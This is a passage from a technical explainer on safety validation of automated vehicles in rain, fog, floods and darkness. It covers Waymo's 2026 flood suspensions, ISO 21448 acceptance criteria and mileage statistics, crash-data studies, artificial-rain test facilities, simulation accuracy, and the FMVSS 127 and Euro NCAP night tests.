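Waymo moved faster on a recall for freeway construction zones. Its Safety Board decided on that recall on 8 June, and every car that could drive without a person had new software by 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Yet *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars were involved in 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes from 1 October to 9 November. So even after completing a software remedy for the flood problem,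 Waymo would need evidence that the updated cars stop for deep water to show that the problem was solved.

### What the interim remedy could not prevent

The interim remedy did not prevent another stranding within a month. On 20 May, more than two inches (5 cm) of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater. According to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*, this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before Waymo's internal triggers took effect. Waymo later said that one car needed recovery and "a handful" were delayed, according to AJC's *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause* (2026).

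San Antonio was different because two flash flood warnings were in force in the area on 20 April, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Off the Kuff's *Waymo to resume service in San Antonio after two flooding incidents*, a blog post that quotes local reporting, also describes a Waymo car stranded in floodwater in the city about two weeks before. Waymo's chronology in the recall report starts on 20 April and does not mention the earlier incident.

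After the Atlanta stranding, Waymo also paused service in Austin, Dallas and Houston. The company said the forecast prompted the Texas pauses, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Waymo pauses driverless car service in Atlanta and Texas* (2026). San Antonio had been without service since late April.

### The Bay Area suspensions of November 2026

Waymo suspended its San Francisco Bay Area service twice in one week, first during a flood and then ahead of a forecast one.

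On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded streets in the Bay Area. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced the number of cars on the road, but did not pause the service until about 11 a.m., according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026), an entry in an incident register based on press reports. One car blocked traffic at the flooded junction of Oak and Cole Streets, and another was disabled at Bayshore Boulevard and Industrial Street. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several robotaxis caused traffic jams because they could not get through flooded streets. The pause also covered the Peninsula and the South Bay, and was still in place at 3 p.m.

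The second suspension began at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, and Waymo announced it the day before. Forecasters expected an atmospheric river, a long band of moist air that brings heavy rain, together with king tides, the highest tides of the year. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, and other officials had asked people to avoid nonessential travel. *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Waymo described the pause as proactive and that Lurie thanked the company for "their decision". *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026) reports Lurie's announcement that Waymo had "agreed" to pause, which suggests some discussion with the city. Neither report mentions an order.

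ABC News reported no stranded robotaxis on the first morning, but the service was closed and the tides were not due to peak until Tuesday and Wednesday. The report is therefore weak evidence of how the cars would have coped.

The day before the first storm suspension, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways because the company's cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The order was unrelated to rain or flooding and still allowed Waymo to operate on city streets.

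### Forecast-based suspension or reaction by each vehicle

Suspending service and improving the car's on-board response reduce different parts of the risk. In the formula from Putze and colleagues, keeping cars away from floods lowers P(T), the probability of meeting the trigger. Teaching the car to stop lowers P(B given T), the probability of hazardous behaviour once it has met the trigger. If weather controls prevent 80% of encounters with deep water, the 20% that still happen, like the one in Atlanta, are just as dangerous as before.

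A forecast also has to come early enough. If a robotaxi has 20 minutes left of a passenger's trip and then needs 15 minutes to reach its depot, the operator has to call it back at least 35 minutes before the streets flood, and earlier if traffic is slow. In December 2025, a power cut across nearly a third of San Francisco led to city-wide gridlock. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dead traffic lights. A storm that floods junctions could trap a fleet in similar gridlock.

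Reducing the fleet, as Waymo did before the pause on 18 November, is a useful intermediate step. With half as many cars on the road, about half as many should get stuck, and each operator has fewer to help. However, a smaller fleet does not change what each car does when it reaches the water.

Suspending service on every doubtful forecast would cancel many trips to prevent few strandings. Suppose there is a 30% chance of flooding, and each of 500 cars has a 1% chance of getting stuck if the streets flood. Suspending service for the day would prevent 1.5 strandings on average and, at 20 trips per car, cancel 10,000 trips. If better software reduced the chance of getting stuck to 0.1%, the same suspension would prevent only 0.15 strandings, so the operator could reserve suspensions for more certain or more severe forecasts. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving,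 said in Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* that pausing was responsible in the short term, but that a robotaxi service must eventually work in bad weather.

An operator should therefore use forecasts to decide how many cars to send out and where, and every car it sends out must be able to stop before reaching deep water, even if it receives no alert.

Restarting the service requires checking the roads as well as the weather. Blocked drains can keep streets flooded after a storm, and a king tide can flood a street on a dry day. An operator that resumes when the rain stops could send its cars back into the same water, so it should reopen flood-prone streets only after someone has confirmed they are clear.

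## Setting acceptance criteria and calculating the exposure needed

Some risk remains however well a car detects and handles bad weather, and the developer has to show that this risk is small enough. ISO 21448 uses an acceptance criterion and a validation target for this, and Putze and colleagues quote its definitions of both. The acceptance criterion is a "criterion representing the absence of an unreasonable level of risk", such as no more than one injury per 20 million km in fog. The validation target is a "value to argue that the acceptance criterion is met", such as 3 million km in fog without a dangerous failure to brake.

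The developer sets the acceptance criterion under Clause 6, before choosing any tests, and sets the validation targets under Clause 9, along with the test methods. One criterion can therefore lead to several targets, such as one for a test track and one for public roads.

### Choosing the criterion

ISO accepts several principles for deciding how much risk is tolerable. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, list four. One of them, minimal endogenous mortality, compares the risk with the lowest natural death rate in the population. The other three lead to different decisions about fog:

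| Principle | What the developer must show | Applied to fog |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good as the existing system (GAMAB) | The new system is no riskier than what it replaces, such as a human driver | The car crashes no more often in fog than human drivers do |
| Positive risk balance | The system prevents more harm than it causes | More crashes in fog can be acceptable if there are far fewer in other weather |
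| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Further reductions are not practicable | The car needs an extra radar if that would cut the risk at a reasonable cost, even if it already outperforms humans |

A comparison with humans also depends on which humans the developer chooses. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a white paper by 11 companies, aims for a positive risk balance against average human driving. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) refers to a competent human driver, which is stricter because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. A fog-specific comparison would also need the distance people drive in fog, which crash databases do not record.

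Criteria usually concern harm, but harm is too rare to test for directly. An annex to the standard therefore converts the tolerable rate of harm into a tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour:

rate of behaviour = rate of harm / (P(exposure) × P(not controllable) × P(severe))

Suppose the limit is one injury per 20 million km in fog, and the hazardous behaviour is braking too late for an obstacle. If a collision is possible in half of the late-braking cases, nobody manages to avoid it in a fifth of those, and half of the collisions injure someone, then one late-braking case in 20 leads to an injury. The car can therefore be allowed to brake too late at most once per million km in fog.

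Weather changes these probabilities. If other drivers see the danger so late in fog that four-fifths of the possible collisions happen, one case in five leads to an injury and the limit falls to one per 4 million km. A developer who took the probabilities from clear-weather data would set a limit for fog four times as high as it should be. Putze and colleagues object that the annex treats the probabilities as known from field data, although they depend on the system under test. They also point out that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, whereas several can cause the same harm and must share the limit.

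### The zero-failure rule

Suppose dangerous failures happen independently and at a constant rate of *r* per kilometre. The number of failures in *d* kilometres then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of none is exp(−*rd*). This is also the chance that a system exactly at the limit passes an event-free test by luck. To show with confidence *C* that the rate is below *r*, the developer has to keep that chance to 1 − *C* or less:

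exp(−*rd*) ≤ 1 − *C*, so *d* ≥ −ln(1 − *C*)/*r*

To show with 95% confidence that the event rate in fog is below one per million km, the fleet must drive 3 million km in fog without an event, because −ln(0.05) is 3.0. If 0.5% of the fleet's distance is in fog, the fleet has to drive 600 million km in total.

| Confidence | Distance in fog | Total fleet distance |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 1.1 million km | 222 million km |
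| 90% | 2.3 million km | 461 million km |
| 95% | 3.0 million km | 599 million km |
| 99% | 4.6 million km | 921 million km |

For scale, Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million miles (275 million km) without a human driver by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). A hundred test cars that each drove 100,000 km a year would need 60 years to reach 600 million km.

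A target based on deaths would take far too much driving to verify. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that human drivers in four urban areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 73 million km, excluding freeways. Showing that an automated car does better than that in fog would take about 219 million km in fog, or about 44 billion km of driving in all weather.

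Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO sets no minimum confidence level and uses 67% in its example. They also quote a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, which suggests that about as much road testing "seems appropriate" for Level 3 as for Level 2. That much testing would be feasible, but the amount does not follow from the formula.

Passing the test does not mean that the car is safe with 95% probability. It means that a car worse than the limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. Even this holds only under several assumptions:

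- **Failures are independent.** Fog comes in banks, so 100 cars may record 3,000 km in the same fog on the same 30 km of road. That is much weaker evidence than 3,000 km in 100 different fogs.
- **The test fog resembles the fog in service.** Three million kilometres at a visibility of 900 metres would reveal little about driving at 400 metres.
- **Someone notices every failure.** A car that cannot detect stopped vans does nothing visibly wrong on an empty road. If reviewers find only half of the failures, the required distance doubles.
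- **The system stays the same.** Neither the sensors nor the software may change in a way that affects the result.

### What one event or a software update does

If the car brakes too late once during the 3 million km, it fails the test. The developer can't keep extending the test until the car passes, because each extension gives a bad system another chance. If the developer responded to a single failure by extending the test to 4.7 million km, the distance that would have been enough if the plan had allowed one failure from the start, a car exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

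The developer can avoid this problem by deciding in advance how many failures to allow. Allowing one failure raises the required distance in fog to 4.7 million km and the fleet total to about 950 million km. Allowing two raises them to 6.3 million km and 1.26 billion km.

A test that allows no failures is the shortest, but cars that meet the criterion often fail it. A car with half the permitted failure rate has a 22% chance of completing 3 million km without a failure. A car with a tenth of the permitted rate still fails the test about one time in four. The developer therefore needs a car that is much better than the criterion requires, or a test plan that allows some failures.

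A software update raises a different problem, because the kilometres already driven are evidence about the old version. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million km a year and gets new software every two months, so that each version covers about 42,000 km in fog. If none of that fog driving produces a failure, the developer can show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate in fog is below 72 per million km.

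Engineers can partly avoid starting again by replaying recorded sensor data through the new software. According to Betschinske and colleagues, this can replace a new road test if only the software has changed and the developer has validated the replay. A new camera, or the same camera in a different position, requires new driving. Replay is also limited because, if the new software would have braked earlier, the recording no longer shows what the car would have seen next.

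### How a good average can hide dangerous fog

The fleet's overall crash rate is much easier to measure than its crash rate in fog, but it can be misleading. The rates in this example are invented and are given in crashes per million km.

| | Share of distance | Human drivers | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99.5% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Fog | 0.5% | 2.0 | 20 |
| All driving | 100% | 1.005 | 0.598 |

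The automated cars crash 41% less often than human drivers overall but ten times as often in fog. Over 100 million km they have about 60 crashes, ten of them in fog, where human drivers would have had one. Keeping the cars off the road in fog would cut the distance driven by 0.5% and the number of crashes by 17%. Developers can't identify that option from an overall figure, so they should record distance and crashes separately for each condition.

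These cars would meet the criterion of a positive risk balance for all driving. ISO separately requires that no known scenario expose particular road users to unreasonable risk, which gives the developer a reason to reject the cars or to exclude fog from the operational design domain.

Splitting the results by condition increases the total exposure needed, because each condition needs enough of its own. If the developer applies the limit of one per million km separately to fog by day, fog at night and fog on wet roads, each needs 3 million km. A looser limit for rare conditions reduces the distance needed. If the overall limit is one per million km and the developer allots 5% of that risk to fog, which makes up 0.5% of the distance, the limit in fog becomes ten per million km. In that case, 60 million fleet km provide enough driving in fog. But someone who rides through a foggy valley every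 morning would face up to ten times the overall limit on those trips.

### What crash data show about light and weather

The most widely quoted finding on light comes from Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*. They matched each of 548 crashes of Level 4 vehicles in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same or a similar place, on the same day of the week and at a similar time of day, then compared the circumstances. The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk (95% confidence interval 2.55 to 10.79) and 0.335 for rain.

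The odds ratio of 5.25 for dawn and dusk describes the mix of crashes, not the risk per kilometre, because every vehicle in the sample crashed. The study therefore cannot show that automated vehicles crash 5.25 times as often at dawn and dusk, as the abstract claims. Suppose human drivers crash once per million km in any light, while automated cars crash once per million km at dawn and dusk and 0.19 times otherwise. If both drive the same share of their distance at dawn and dusk, the odds ratio is about 5.25, although the automated cars are never worse than the humans. The low figure for rain could likewise arise if operators kept their test cars off the road when it rained. In their supplement, Abdel-Aty and Ding call the frequency of accidents per distance travelled "crucial".

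The data have other weaknesses:

- Time of day largely determines whether it is dawn or dusk. Matching on it removes much of the difference that the study tries to measure, and the result then rests on fewer crashes.
- In the full data, which include Level 2 cars, only 3.5% of automated-vehicle crashes happened at dawn or dusk, against 4.9% for human drivers. The matched result points the other way.
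- People were driving some of the "automated" vehicles. In 72% of the 67 crashes in which a Level 4 vehicle hit a human-driven one from behind, it was in manual mode.
- California requires companies that test automated vehicles to report damage of any amount, whereas the human crashes come from a police database. The comparison therefore sets some scratches against more serious collisions.

Low sun can blind a camera, so the finding is a good reason to test at dawn and dusk, but it is not a usable estimate of the risk.

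Newer studies address some of these problems. Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 736 Level 4 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same areas.

Of those 64 crashes, 26 (41%) happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes. But Waymo had a much lower overall crash rate. If its cars and human drivers covered the same share of their distance in the dark, Waymo's crash rate would be about half the human rate in the dark and about a quarter of it in the light. If robotaxis drive a larger share of their distance in the dark, Waymo's rate there would be lower still. Teoh and colleagues had no mileage by light or road surface, so they could not calculate the actual rates. They also counted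 dawn and dusk as light, so their results cannot be used to test the 2024 finding.

Two of the 64 crashes (3%) happened on a wet road, compared with 5% for human drivers. With so few crashes, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 11%. The table of crash conditions has no entry for fog.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, needed no mileage data because the study compared only the mix of crash types, using 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024. Single-vehicle crashes and turns across another vehicle's path made up a much smaller share of crashes for driverless vehicles than for human-driven ones. Jang gives no results by weather or light and does not try to reconcile the findings with those of Abdel-Aty and Ding.

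The paper's warnings about the federal data are more useful here. Under one common definition of driverless operation, 455 of the 456 crashes were Waymo's, so "driverless" results may describe a single company. Empty cars also account for about 42% of the apparent gap in injuries between automated and human-driven vehicles. A developer whose acceptance criterion counts injuries should therefore check how much of any improvement comes from empty cars.

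None of these studies gives a crash rate for fog, rain or dusk. Teoh and colleagues call for compulsory mileage reports, broken down by month, location and whether a human supervises, but these would not separate wet kilometres from dry ones. Operators could supply the missing figures from their own logs, which can record the weather and light throughout each trip.

### Ways to cut the mileage

Several methods can shorten the test, but each relies on an assumption in place of the kilometres not driven. The distances below are for the fog example, with a limit of one failure per million km and 95% confidence where the method provides a confidence level.

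| Method | Distance in the example | Added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted routes | 30 million km in total, 3 million of them in fog | Fog on the chosen routes is like fog elsewhere |
| Importance sampling | 0.3 million km in fog | The developer knows which conditions matter and how common they are |
| Surrogate measures | 0.2 million km in fog | Near misses and crashes have the same causes |
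| Prior evidence | 1 million km in fog | The new system behaves like the old one |

**Targeted routes** reduce the driving in clear weather, but not the distance needed in fog. If the team chooses places and times with fog on 10% of the distance driven, it needs 30 million km to collect 3 million in fog. The fog in a river valley at dawn may differ from fog on a coastal motorway, and so may the traffic. ISO allows developers to choose routes by how critical they are, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published calculation of how much driving this saves.

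**Importance sampling** deliberately over-represents dangerous conditions, then weights the results to match normal driving. Suppose dense fog makes up 5% of foggy driving and causes all the failures. An overall limit of one failure per million km then allows 20 per million km in dense fog, which takes 150,000 km to test. If half of the foggy test distance is in dense fog, the team needs 300,000 km in total, a tenth of the original distance. This saving depends on the assumption that light fog causes no failures. The 150,000 km in light fog would show only that its failure rate is below 20 per million km, so without that assumption the test would establish an overall limit of 19 per million km instead of one. Researchers often use importance sampling in simulation, but Betschinske and colleagues found no example of its use on real roads.

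**Surrogate measures** indicate how close the car came to a crash in events that are more common than crashes. One example is the time left before a collision when the car starts to brake hard. Suppose the car comes within 1.5 seconds of a collision 1,000 times per million km in fog, and within 1 second 100 times. If the number keeps falling tenfold with each half-second, the car will come within half a second 10 times per million km and crash once. A 200,000 km test would give about 200 events within 1.5 seconds, 20 of them within 1 second, which is enough for a rough estimate of the crash rate. Extreme value theory provides better ways to extrapolate to crashes. Betschinske and colleagues consider it promising, and cite work in which it gave collision rates consistent with traffic statistics after much less driving.

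Extrapolating from near misses may work poorly for fog, however. A car that detects a van late brakes hard and records a near miss, whereas a car that never detects it records nothing before the crash. The second kind of failure is not the extreme end of a continuous range of near misses. The test car would need a separate reference sensor to measure the distance to obstacles its own system has missed.

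Bayesian statistics combine **prior evidence** about the failure rate with new data. If a previous model provides evidence worth 2 million event-free km in fog, the new one needs only 1 million more. The starting belief about the failure rate, called the prior, has a large effect even without earlier data. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives the same 3 million km as the zero-failure rule. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, gives 1.9 million. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is an accepted way to include other knowledge, because even small changes to a system can greatly alter its behaviour.

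After reviewing these and other methods, they concluded that none can fully replace driving on real roads. But developers can reduce what they must show by road driving if they split the failure rate, as an annex to ISO 21448 does, into how often the car meets a trigger and how likely it is to fail when it does. If road data show that a car in fog meets a stationary obstacle once every 10,000 km, it may fail in at most 1% of those encounters to stay within one failure per million km. Showing that with 95% confidence takes 299 staged encounters without a failure. For 95% confidence in the combined failure rate, the developer can estimate each part with 97.5% confidence, which raises the number of encounters to 368. The staged fog and obstacles must still represent those on the road, and if the encounters are simulated, the developer also needs evidence that the simulation is accurate enough.

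## Testing in rain, fog, snow, glare and darkness

A developer can stage 368 encounters with a stopped van instead of waiting to accumulate 3 million km of driving in fog, which would be impractical. The staged tests can replace that driving only if the staged weather affects the car as natural weather does.

### A test campaign for one trigger

Suppose a developer wants to allow driving in rain of up to 7.6 mm/h but has found that rain is a triggering condition because it makes the car detect pedestrians late. From 60 km/h, with a half-second delay and braking of 5 m/s² on a wet road, the car needs 36 metres to stop, so it must detect a pedestrian at least that far away. The developer would need several kinds of test to show that it can.

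| Test | What the team does | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | Sprays one sensor and measures the lost signal | How droplets on the window affect that sensor, and whether cleaning works | The software and the brakes |
| Rain facility or climate chamber | Parks the car in artificial rain, with a dummy at set distances | Detection distance at a measured rain rate, as often as needed | Long distances, high speeds, wind and traffic |
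| Test track | Drives at a dummy on a wet road | Whether the whole car stops in time | Most kinds of rain, since each run takes time |
| Simulation | Varies rain, speed and pedestrian in thousands of runs | Which combinations are worst, according to the model | Any effect that the model leaves out |
| Public road | Drives in natural rain and records it | How the car copes with real rain, including triggers nobody listed | Dangerous encounters, which the team cannot safely stage or repeat |

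The team should use the results of each test to design the next. If the component test shows that droplets on the camera window impair the camera more than rain in the air, the team should run the facility test with a freshly wiped window and again with one that has been wet for ten minutes. The simulation then needs to model droplets on the window as well as falling rain.

Results from the test facility and the road can also differ. Suppose the car detects dummies at 45 metres in the facility but pedestrians at only 32 metres on the road, at the same measured rain rate. The facility is missing something that is present on the road, perhaps spray from other vehicles, so the developer should not average the two distances.

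*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists several test facilities. Jtown in Japan can produce fog, artificial sunlight and street lighting, and its published rain settings are 30, 50 and 80 mm/h. The outdoor rain system at CARISSMA in Germany reaches about 104 mm/h, and the PAVIN platform in France produces fog and rain in a controlled space. Jtown's published settings would not suit a developer with a rainfall limit of 7.6 mm/h, because the lowest is about four times that.

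Snow and glare are harder to stage. Machine-made snow usually consists of frozen droplets, which are rounder and denser than natural flakes, so developers also need tests at winter sites. A lamp can dazzle a camera, but its light spreads out with distance, while sunlight barely does. Testing with the real sun requires a track that points towards it and leaves little time. At a latitude of 50° around the equinox, the sun climbs from 4° to 6° above the horizon in about 12 minutes.

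### Why 50 mm/h from sprinklers differs from 50 mm/h of rain

A rain rate measures how much water reaches the ground, but a sensor responds to the drops in the air. A simple model shows how different these can be. Suppose all the drops have diameter *D* and fall at speed *v*, and there are *N* of them in each cubic metre. The rain rate *R* is the volume of water that lands on a square metre each second:

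R = N × (π/6)D³ × v

Each drop removes about twice as much light from a beam as its cross-section would block, because it also deflects light that passes close by. The attenuation factor *k* from the fog model is therefore 2 × N × (π/4)D², which equals 3R/(Dv). Since visibility (MOR) is about 3/k:

MOR ≈ Dv/R

At 50 mm/h, with typical fall speeds for natural drops, the formula gives:

| Drop diameter | Fall speed | Visibility |
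|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 2 m/s | 72 m |
| 1 mm | 4 m/s | 288 m |
| 2 mm | 6.5 m/s | 936 m |

Natural rain contains drops of many sizes. At 50 mm/h, a nozzle that produces a fine spray could make the rain look like thick fog, while one that produces large drops would leave visibility close to a kilometre.

Fall speed also matters. Large drops need to fall many metres to reach their full speed. A 4 mm drop released at rest from 3 metres lands at about 6.4 m/s, compared with about 8.8 m/s in natural rain. Because the drops fall more slowly, the air near the ground holds almost 40% more of them at the same rain rate.

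The intensity of artificial rain may also differ from the facility's setting. Xia and colleagues cite measurements by the European project ROADVIEW, in which a setting of 50 mm/h produced an average of 31.2 mm/h at CARISSMA and about 39 mm/h at PAVIN. ROADVIEW also found that the rain could be uneven across the test area.

The last difference is the length of the rain zone. With 1 mm drops at 50 mm/h, a LiDAR pulse keeps 66% of its strength after travelling out and back through 20 metres of rain, but only 12% through 100 metres. If sprinklers cover only 20 of the 100 metres between the car and a dummy, the test will greatly understate the loss. Increasing the water fivefold would correct this, but it would also put five times as much water on the sensor's window.

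In one PAVIN study that Xia and colleagues review, the number of LiDAR points on a target fell as the rain increased from 20 mm/h, then partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The researchers attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the drops and where they fell. A developer who looked only at the rainfall settings might wrongly conclude that LiDAR works better at 120 mm/h than in somewhat lighter rain.

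### Measuring equivalent rainfall

Xia and colleagues propose describing artificial rain by the natural rain it most resembles along a particular path. For reference, they collected more than 10,000 one-minute samples of natural rain over a year in Zhengzhou, China, using a laser instrument that sorted the drops into 32 sizes and 32 fall speeds. A separate dataset, RainSense, provided 728 sets of sensor recordings of dummies in natural rain. Both datasets cover rain of up to 20 mm/h.

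They then measured artificial rain at 45 points under a group of three nozzles, in an area 2.4 metres wide and 7.2 metres long. The facility was on its "drizzle" setting. The method has four steps:

1. At each point, compare the mix of drop sizes and speeds with natural rain of nearly the same rate. A score of 1 would be a perfect match, and combinations of size and speed that the natural rain lacks lower the score.
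2. Average the rain rates along a path, giving more weight to points with higher scores. Two points with 10 and 20 mm/h and scores of 0.6 and 0.2 give an equivalent rate of 12.5 mm/h, rather than 15.
3. Calculate an uncertainty band from the variation along the path, and widen it if the drops are unrealistic.
4. Point a LiDAR at a dummy 20 metres away. Widen the band again if the number of points on the dummy, or their average reflectivity, lies outside the range for natural rain of that rate.

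The facility produced very different rain on paths roughly half a metre apart. Path VI lies between Paths IV and V.

| Path | Plain average (mm/h) | Equivalent rate (mm/h) | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10.96 | 8.40 ± 0.95 | 0.49 |
| II | 15.84 | 13.19 ± 1.75 | 0.23 |
| III | 15.18 | 13.03 ± 1.55 | 0.25 |
| IV | 11.31 | 11.54 ± 0.31 | 0.43 |
| V | 6.41 | 5.48 ± 0.87 | 0.69 |
| VI | 8.86 | 8.28 ± 0.34 | 0.46 |

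Five of the six equivalent rates count as heavy rain under PAS 1883, although the facility was set to drizzle. A car is wide enough to span several paths, so sensors on its left and right sides could be exposed to quite different rain.

Xia and colleagues recommend Paths IV and VI, which combine narrow bands with moderate realism. For the developer with a limit of 7.6 mm/h, Path VI would be a sensible choice because its rain intensity is slightly above that limit. Paths II and III, closest to the centre of the spray, had the most rain but the least realistic drops. Much of the artificial rain consisted of small, slow drops.

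Path V had the most realistic drops, but the LiDAR recorded far more points on the dummy there than it did in natural rain. Realistic drops therefore do not guarantee a realistic effect on the sensor, which is a good reason for the fourth step.

The uncertainty bands look too narrow. On Path IV, the reported variation between points implies a standard error of about 0.6 mm/h for nine measurements, but the band before any widening is only 0.18 mm/h, possibly because the calculation treats interpolated values as extra measurements. The band also describes only the path's average rain intensity, and individual points on Path IV typically differ from that average by about 1.9 mm/h.

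The evidence comes from one facility at one setting, and conventional measures of uniformity would have selected the same two paths. The team measured rain over only 7.2 metres, although the dummy was 20 metres away. They tested LiDAR returns from the dummy, but not whether software recognised it or a car braked. The natural-rain samples stop at 20 mm/h, so the framework cannot yet be used to determine what natural rain is equivalent to 50 mm/h from a sprinkler.

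Standard test methods would make facilities easier to compare. Xia and colleagues report that an ISO working group is developing tests for perception sensors in adverse weather, including rain. The group is building on ISO/DIS 13228, a draft standard for basic LiDAR performance tests.

### When a simulation is credible

A simulation needs to be accurate enough for its particular purpose, since none is accurate enough for every purpose. Xia and colleagues distinguish two kinds of evidence for this accuracy. Direct evidence comes from comparing simulated conditions with real ones, such as the drops in simulated and natural rain. Indirect evidence comes from comparing the results, such as how far away a detector finds a pedestrian in simulated and real conditions.

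Suppose a developer wants to use a simulation to choose the car's speed in fog. The developer simulates the distance at which the car detects a van in daylight at four visibilities, then measures that distance in real fog, with 20 runs at each visibility. The measured figure is the distance at or beyond which the car detected the van in at least 19 of the 20 runs, because an average would hide late detections. All values are illustrative, and the simulated distances come from the earlier fog model.

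| Visibility (MOR) | Simulated distance | Measured distance | Simulation too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 277 m | 270 m | 3% |
| 200 m | 139 m | 131 m | 6% |
| 100 m | 69 m | 60 m | 15% |
| 50 m | 35 m | 24 m | 46% |

An error of 6% can be enough to cause a collision. At a visibility of 200 metres, the simulation indicates that the car can stop in time from 113 km/h, with the same 0.5-second delay and 4 m/s² braking as before. If the car detects the van at 131 metres, it will hit the van at about 28 km/h. Any overestimate of the detection distance is therefore dangerous when choosing a safe speed, whereas an underestimate only makes the car slower than necessary.

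The developer could therefore use 90% of the simulated distance. That gives 249 metres at a visibility of 400 metres and 125 metres at 200 metres, both below the measured distances. At a visibility of 100 metres it gives 62 metres, which is still more than the measured distance. With this margin, the simulation is usable at visibilities between 200 and 400 metres, where the developer has measurements at both ends. It is not usable at 100 metres or below, and the point between 100 and 200 metres where it fails is unknown. The result does not cover pedestrians, darkness or a different camera.

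Two kinds of uncertainty could change this conclusion. With only 20 runs, the true success rate could be as low as 78% at 95% confidence even if 19 succeed. The visibility measurement may also be wrong. If the instrument read 200 metres when the true visibility was 182, the simulation should have used 182. Its result would then have been 126 metres, which is 4% too low instead of 6% too high.

The developer should choose the margin before looking at the measurements, and check it on new ones. Otherwise the developer could adjust the model until it matched the measurements at these four visibilities, and learn little about its accuracy at others.

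### Darkness as a pass/fail test

Light is easier to control than rain, and US regulators have defined a repeatable test in darkness. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) 127 requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and other light vehicles. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, gives the test conditions in *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

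For the dark tests, the light on the road, apart from the car's own, must be 0.2 lux or less. Testers run them once with low beams and once with high beams. They use an adult mannequin in three situations:

| Mannequin | Its speed | Car's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the right | 5 km/h | 10 to 60 km/h |
| Stands in the car's path | 0 | 10 to 55 km/h |
| Walks in the same direction as the car | 5 km/h | 10 to 65 km/h |

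The car must warn the driver and then brake by itself without touching the mannequin. Testers can choose any speed in the range, so a manufacturer cannot tune the car for a single speed. They hold the speed steady from four seconds before the expected collision. In a crossing-pedestrian test at 60 km/h, the car is then 67 metres from the collision point.

The rule also controls details that could change the result. The headlamps must be aimed correctly and the sensors must be clean. The moon may be in any phase, but the car must not drive towards it when it is low in the sky.

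The test conditions are precise, but they leave out most of the difficult weather and lighting. The road is dry, with very good grip, and there is no rain or fog. Daylight tests need at least 2,000 lux and exclude driving towards or away from a low sun. The test does not cover light levels between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, a range that includes dusk, most lit streets and all of PAS 1883's low ambient light category. The standard does require the car to detect when a blocked sensor degrades its performance and to tell the driver.

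The rule applies to vehicles made from 1 September 2029, with an extra year for small manufacturers. In late November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main date to 1 September 2031. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, describes the change as a proposal, so the 2029 date still stood in early December, although the title of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* implies that the change is final. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and found it odd that the government was also speeding up the deployment of automated vehicles, which rely on automatic braking.

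### Euro NCAP's tests in poor light and weather

Euro NCAP, which gives new cars safety ratings in Europe, also tests whether cars brake for pedestrians at night. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026) sets approach speeds of 10 to 60 km/h. In some tests, an adult crosses from either side or a child runs out from behind parked vehicles, under street lighting and with the car's low beams on. In another, an adult walks along an unlit road, and testers use high beams if the car has automatic ones as standard. Unlike the US rule, the crossing tests give partial credit when the car hits the dummy at a reduced speed.

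All these track tests are run on a dry surface, without rain or snow, and with visibility of more than 1 km. For rain, fog, low sun and dirt or ice on the sensors, Euro NCAP relies on data from real driving, which manufacturers must use to show that the braking function remains available. In *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, Palao, Schram and colleagues accept some loss of performance in such conditions. They explain that consumer tests have to be repeatable in different laboratories, and hope to include more variation in weather and light from 2029.

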